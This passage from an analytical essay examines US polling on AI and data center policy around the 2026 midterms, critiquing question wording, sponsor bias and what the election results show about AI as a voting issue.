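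Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, himself a populist, called the pairing "a weird juxtaposition" and asked why Democrats couldn't reduce corporate power while also fixing bottlenecks and building more. Abundance advocates were harsher. Jonathan Chait of *The Atlantic* called the poll "literally worthless," saying its sponsor had chosen the language to get the result it wanted. Adam Jentleson, a Democratic strategist, pointed out that candidates usually promise to "cut red tape," which he expected to do better than talk of bottlenecks. Eric Levitz of Vox objected that abundance reforms are meant to help Democrats govern well rather than win elections.

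Dan Cohen, the pollster who advised on the survey, said voters held a traditional view of the economy, in which corporations have too much power and ordinary Americans don't get their fair share. Demand Progress' *PRESS CALL* (2025) announced a briefing at which he would answer the critics. After Derek Thompson and Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked the poll at a conference, Demand Progress' director, Sean Vitka, replied that the group had tested a hybrid message and found that abundance carried "a clear political cost" (Demand Progress, 2025). The Common Dreams article defended the wording by noting that Klein and Thompson's book uses "bottleneck" more than a dozen times and never uses "red tape". It also weakened Levitz's objection by quoting Thompson presenting abundance as the way for Trump's opponents to win elections.

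But an accurate summary of a book can still be a poor campaign message. Agreeing with the abundance text meant opposing community groups and environmental regulations, whereas agreeing with the populist text meant opposing big corporations. Neither candidate in the unlabeled test promised more homes or cheaper energy. One promised to fight corruption, which almost everyone favors, so the 82 percent figure is little evidence of how many voters want to break up monopolies. The hybrid result is the best reply to Murphy, but the hybrid message combined populism with deregulation, while he had proposed combining it with building more.

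Democrats preferred the populist message by 42 points, so a more favorably worded abundance message would probably narrow that lead but not reverse it. Independents preferred the populist message by 16 points, and better wording might remove much of that lead. The messages were about the economy in general, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI.

### Guardrails without a freeze

Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank, has promoted abundance and criticized economic populism. In July 2026, it and the polling firm GBAO surveyed 1,000 registered voters. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker 2026) concludes that voters want strong protections but "aren't ready to freeze innovation."

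Parts of the poll support that conclusion well. Eighty-one percent thought AI would probably speed up scientific research and lead to medical breakthroughs. Only 5 percent said AI needed no regulation, and 84 percent supported safety standards for the most powerful models. When respondents compared concerns, online predators, scams and misuse of personal data ranked far above the pace of AI development, and competition with China came last. These results give Democrats good reason to talk about children's chatbots and deepfakes before superintelligence. The ranking also suggests that RMG's question about China doesn't reflect what voters worry about most.

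The evidence that voters reject a freeze is weaker. Eighty percent agreed that the country needs a comprehensive plan to understand AI, protect people and introduce the technology carefully, but nearly everyone could find something to agree with in that statement. A pause on building data centers had 65 percent support, yet Whittaker counts it among the "extremes" that voters reject, because it ranked in the bottom three of the policies tested. Pausing data center construction until regulations exist is also different from pausing AI itself.

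Support for a pause also depends on which answers a poll offers. In a June poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners, 49 percent supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16 percent opposed it and 27 percent chose neither, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Someone could play down the result by reporting that less than half the public supports a moratorium, or play it up by reporting that supporters outnumber opponents three to one.

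Abundance Democrats have some room to argue for building data centers with conditions attached. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), a survey by the progressive polling project Navigator, found that protecting consumers while building data centers was the most appealing approach. But some voters will be skeptical of promises of economic growth. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which 46 percent of voters thought AI would probably hurt the economy, up 9 points from December.

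### Two polls on preemption in the same week

Groups on opposite sides polled voters in late November 2025, while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, had Morning Consult survey 1,978 registered voters on November 22–24. Demand Progress had Tavern Research survey 2,257 likely voters on November 24–25.

Morning Consult asked people to choose between "a single national development policy" for AI and 50 states "mandating their own development policies." They chose the national policy by 71 to 29 percent. After answering about a dozen more questions, most of them about the drawbacks of "fragmented" state laws, they chose it again by 75 to 25 percent. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) put the 75 percent figure at the top of its findings. TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), from June, had reported 76 percent, also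 after respondents heard about the options.

TechNet published the full questionnaire, which shows that the one-sided questions added only 4 points. Most of the result came from the original choice, in which respondents couldn't answer "unsure" or ask for national rules alongside state ones. The question also didn't mention that Congress might block state laws before passing any rules of its own. Later in the survey, 70 percent agreed that national standards would be crucial but could "still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents."

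Tavern's results pointed the other way. According to Demand Progress, 70 percent of Democrats wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill, and 15 percent wanted them to support it. Among independents, 79 percent wanted them to oppose it and 4 percent wanted them to support it. At least one question called preemption "Republicans' policy," which encourages Democrats to answer as partisans. Sixty-one percent of Democrats also said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who backed the bill. But 14 percent of independents said they would be more likely to support such a member, over three times the 4 percent who wanted Democratic leaders to support the bill. That mismatch is a good reason not to read such answers as predictions of votes.

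Other polls suggest that Demand Progress was closer to the truth about a ban on state laws. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked voters about the proposed moratorium in June 2025. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 18 percent supported it and 55 percent opposed it. Among Kamala Harris voters, 14 percent supported it and 65 percent opposed it. Third Way's poll asked about eliminating state laws that slow down innovation, wording that a supporter of preemption might use. Whittaker gives support as 15 percent in one place and 37 percent in another, which may be strong and total support. Even the higher figure is a minority, though 76 percent of the same respondents agreed that the country needs national standards. Many voters evidently want national rules without abolishing the states' rules, and TechNet's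 question did not offer that option.

A client's choice of questions can skew even a reputable firm's poll. In December 2025 Morning Consult also polled 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of Big Tech. Sixty-nine percent agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63 percent agreed that it would expose young people to harmful content, according to the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). A month earlier, 55 percent of the voters surveyed for TechNet were optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives. Both results can be accurate, but each client asked about the side of AI it wanted to publicize. Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* went further, asking whether it should be easier or harder to develop AI that helps researchers "find cures for rare diseases."

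Sponsors' polls can disagree even about which candidate is ahead. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports that two super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, shared competing polls of the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The poll from Public First, which supports stronger AI safeguards, showed its preferred candidate, Alex Bores, in the lead. The poll from Leading the Future, which Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes as backed by technology executives and investors, did not. The polls could have differed without any dishonesty by the pollsters, either because they made different assumptions about turnout or because each group could choose not to release an unfavorable poll.

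## Whether AI moves votes, and what strategists make of the polls

Most voters want stricter AI rules, but very few call AI the issue that matters most to them. In December 2025, the progressive pollster Navigator surveyed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in panel. Russell and colleagues report that 60 percent wanted more regulation of AI, including 63 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of independents.

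### Where AI ranks among issues

Early in 2026 Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling and data firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. Its *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* also reports that AI had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. But AI had plenty of room to rise from so low on the list, and it could still matter little to most voters.

In October a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue most important to their vote. Fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place, while 22 percent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report both results in *Was this the AI election?* and add that AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and above crime, gun policy and racism in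 a Times/Siena poll of battleground states.

The order of issues that far down a list means little, since half a percent of 1,000 respondents is five people. Crime's low rank is a reason to be cautious about this kind of question, because crime has surely influenced some votes even in years when hardly anyone put it first, and AI could do the same.

Polls may also miss some worry about AI because voters name a related issue instead. In an October NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters chose AI data centers as the top issue and a plurality chose the cost of living. Christian Britschgi, who discusses the poll in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), argues that people object to data centers mainly because they expect higher electricity prices, so anger about data centers adds to anger about prices. That is plausible, but to check it a pollster would have to ask cost-of-living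 voters what they blamed, and many might say rent or groceries.

Pollsters can also raise concern just by mentioning AI. In March 2026 Blue Rose found that 56 percent of people were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52 percent were concerned about either losing a job for any reason. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure should be no higher than the second.

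### The 56 percent figure

After the election, a headline claimed that 56 percent of voters "cite AI" in their vote. *Tech Insider* (2026), a post by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), repeats the headline without giving a source for the number. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, traces the number through Politico to NBC's exit poll, in which 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

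The headline is misleading because the pollster named the factor for voters to rate, and voters could call several factors major. The question also seems to have been about data centers more than AI technology. Britschgi and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe it as a question about AI data centers. CBS reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. NBC and CBS have long shared an exit poll, so the CBS report is probably not independent confirmation.

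The Republican polling firm Cygnal used a different design after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said that AI came last among the options for what drove people's votes, at 1 percent, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. This is compatible with NBC's 56 percent, because a voter who cared most about prices and second most about a proposed data center would count toward NBC's figure but not Cygnal's. Neither question can show whether the proposed data center changed that voter's choice of candidate.

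### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. The table shows three that published figures for both parties.

| Poll | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Chose neither party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigator, December 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% |

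The Republican lead on AI in the Times/Siena poll is within the margin of error. A pollster would need nearly 8,000 respondents, before weighting, for a 2-point lead at those levels to be statistically clear. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in the same poll Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and on immigration, by 8 on the cost of living and by 10 on the deficit. If voters with no opinion about AI had picked the party they liked better in general, Democrats should have led on AI as well. So AI was a relatively weak issue for Democrats in September, even if they were not actually behind.

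The poll also found large differences by gender and age. Republicans led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women. They led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30.

Two other September polls favored Democrats. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,074 likely voters by telephone and online on September 16–17 and 20, and its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* called the Democratic advantage "significant." Rasmussen has a reputation for results that favor Republicans, so its finding is hard to attribute to partisan sympathy. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,401 registered voters on September 18–21. The likely voters among them trusted Democrats more, according to Mills and Curi's (2026) *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028*.

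Both firms began interviewing after the Times published its poll. AI researchers' warnings of disaster were in the news then, and Rothschild notes that President Trump was attacking the so-called doomers. Opinion could have moved towards Democrats that week. Likely voters may also have been more Democratic than other voters, in a year when Democrats went on to win by wide margins.

Navigator's two polls give some evidence of a longer trend. Democrats went from 2 points behind to 9 points ahead, a bigger change than sampling error would normally produce if the October sample was about as large as December's. The later results describe the Republican side as "Trump and Republicans," and Trump's name probably put some people off. But the Republican share fell by only 2 points while the Democratic share rose by 9, so most of the change came from people who had previously chosen neither party.

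Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 44 percent of voters still trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 26 percent on jobs and the economy and 20 percent on immigration. Opinion of AI itself was also unsettled, moving from a net 9 points unfavorable in September to a net 1 point favorable in October.

On a narrower question, which party voters trust more to hold AI executives accountable, Democrats led Republicans by 7 to 10 points in four swing House districts. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Workbench Strategy conducted the polls for Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that was about to run ads on the subject. Accountability is the part of AI policy on which Democrats would expect to do best, and a question about which party would help American AI companies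 succeed might have favored Republicans.

### Advertising in the 2026 campaign

Democratic campaigns spent money on the issue, whatever voters told pollsters. The Tech Oversight Project found that candidates and their allies used "tech accountability" messages in paid advertising in 136 federal and governors' races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones.

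The group, which campaigns against Big Tech, urged Democrats to "step on the gas" and reject Silicon Valley fundraisers. Its count is broad because staff searched for terms including "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," so an ad about children's safety on social media counted the same as one about AI. The group compares its 2026 count with only two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024, but the earlier figure covers a narrower category. The group also probably missed some ads, because its monitoring service left out some stations and all streaming television.

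Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to air them, and that so many campaigns reaching the same conclusion is "profound and decisive." But many candidates may have been following the same advice rather than reaching that conclusion independently. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its "red box" messaging for almost half of key battleground races. A red box is public text on a website that tells outside groups what a campaign would like them to say, because the campaign may not coordinate with them privately.

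Operatives from both parties also said that messages against data centers were performing poorly, according to a *New York Post* report cited by Britschgi. In an analysis of advertising data posted after the election, Dave Vorland found that Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Britschgi argues that Democrats could not stand out by opposing data centers because Republicans had turned against them too. Another possibility is that candidates in difficult districts advertised more and tried more messages. An analyst could check this by comparing each candidate's result with the district's previous vote.

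Blue Rose has better evidence that the message can work. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026, and estimated how much each video increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. Unlike the Demand Progress poll, these tests dealt with AI directly and measured changes in support.

Still, survey participants watch the whole video and hear no reply from the other side, and the effect may fade before election day. Blue Rose's sample script also promises far more than AI regulation: a new job for anyone who loses one to AI, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires. A Democrat who adopted the script's anger at AI companies without its promises could not expect the same effect.

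### What voters did in November

The clearest results were on data centers. Voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centers and rejecting 13 that would have supported them, according to Mills. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily pointed out that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike. That is good news for a candidate who wants to restrict data centers, but it gives Democrats no advantage over Republicans who want the same.

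In the races for office, CBS News found that most voters who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats, and concluded that this opposition had helped Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Since large majorities everywhere were opposed and Democrats won heavily, most opponents would probably have voted for Democrats even if the issue had changed nobody's vote.

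Governors' races have the same problem. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. But Greg Abbott, the defeated governor of Texas, had also become more skeptical of data centers before the election, as had Josh Shapiro, who won reelection in Pennsylvania.

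Most midterm voters appeared exhausted by Trump, according to the AP Voter Poll, a survey of all 50 states reported in PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). That is a simpler explanation for the Democratic landslide than AI. Journalists disagreed about how much AI contributed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers had helped fuel Democratic victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, although AI could still have influenced some votes without deciding most races.

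### The Hart poll of primary voters

Four days after the election, Democratic officials, strategists, advocacy groups and unions met in San Francisco to discuss the 2028 presidential race. Who Decides, a group that supports AI regulation, hosted the meeting, where attendees received a new poll by Hart Research. Hart had surveyed 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters between October 26 and November 3 in six states that expect to vote early: South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia.

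In a poll reported by Axios, 83 percent of respondents said the next Democratic presidential nominee should refuse campaign money from AI companies. Ninety-one percent wanted the nominee to have a plan for AI, and 88 percent wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. Seventy-six percent thought states should keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government. *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Axios report, gives these figures but does not say who paid for the poll. A representative of the host told Axios that voters would judge candidates on whether they could turn an AI plan into law, and that participants had left convinced that 2028 would be the "AI election."

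The sample was large enough that chance hardly affects the 83 percent figure, and a presidential candidate has to win over these voters first. But respondents give up nothing by saying a candidate should refuse the money, and some might answer differently if told that the Republican nominee would accept it. And almost nobody would object to a candidate having a plan. The results suggest that taking AI companies' money would be awkward for a Democrat in the primaries. They don't show that voters would choose between two Democrats based on who took the money, and they don't cover independents or the general electorate.

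### How strategists read the record

Rishi Bharwani, the US director of Reset Tech, a nonprofit that advocates technology regulation, told Axios that Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage" on an issue that had been open to either party. Navigator's October poll supports his claim, but the Times/Siena poll from September does not. Reset Tech also commissioned an analysis of 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates. Mills and Curi report that the candidates' mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled in the first nine and a half months of 2026. These mentions indicate what politicians think voters care about, and they include subjects such as phone bans in schools.

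Representative Lori Trahan, whose draft preemption bill the Democratic AI commission had rejected in June, reads the midterm results as a vote for AI guardrails and wants her party to enact them before 2028. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, is right that the public supports guardrails, but the evidence for that comes from polls, not the midterms. The ballot measures were about data centers, and voting against a data center near one's home doesn't show support for safety tests of AI models.

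Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of super PACs, makes a more careful argument. He thinks AI can matter in elections without being a top issue for most people, because politicians win by "stitching together intense voters," even if each group is small. Hashim and colleagues compare AI with gun safety and abortion. In a House race with 300,000 votes, half a percent of voters is 1,500 people, enough to decide a very close contest. But they would all have to prefer the same side on AI, and many would have voted for that side's candidate anyway. Polls that ask only for a top issue can't show how many would switch.

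Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas, Michigan and several congressional districts for the Bench, an organization that recruits and supports Democratic candidates, is one of the more cautious strategists. He said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control," rather than being angry about one specific thing AI was doing. He also warned against treating some opposition to data centers as a national mandate, since parts of the country want economic development. Mamo is right that people can oppose a data center nearby without wanting a national ban. But his claim that some places want development is harder to reconcile with the 13 ballot contests in which voters rejected proposals that would have helped data centers.

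Democrats who want to promise growth with guardrails can cite Navigator's test from December 2025. Respondents read an argument for building more data centers and then one of two replies. The first, which called for building them while protecting consumers and the environment, had a net rating of +44 points. The second, which called for trying to slow or stop construction, had +4. At the time, respondents were split almost evenly between supporting a local data center, opposing one and not being sure. By November 2026 large majorities were opposed, so the second reply might now do much better. The first reply also demanded that tech companies "pay their fair share," which a populist could say too. Third Way's poll likewise found broad support for protections, most of which a populist could endorse.

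Some Democrats have a financial reason for caution. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC network, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025, and it supports candidates of both parties. By Gage's count, however, AI-focused super PACs favoring AI safety or populism spent $44.4 million in 2026, while those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five targets of another populist group, Guardrails Alliance. Hashim notes that Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, and expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less.

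Both sets of results come from a landslide election, in which groups that attacked vulnerable Republicans were likely to look successful. The spending totals cover only AI-focused super PACs, not everything technology executives gave to candidates and parties. Leading the Future can also pressure Democrats without winning general elections, by funding a primary challenger.

Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that in November Adam Hamilton won in Kansas as a religious moderate and Abdul El-Sayed won as a progressive, so moderates and populists can each point to a victory. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues that the Democrats had no plan for AI, only "various tribes warring in the dark."
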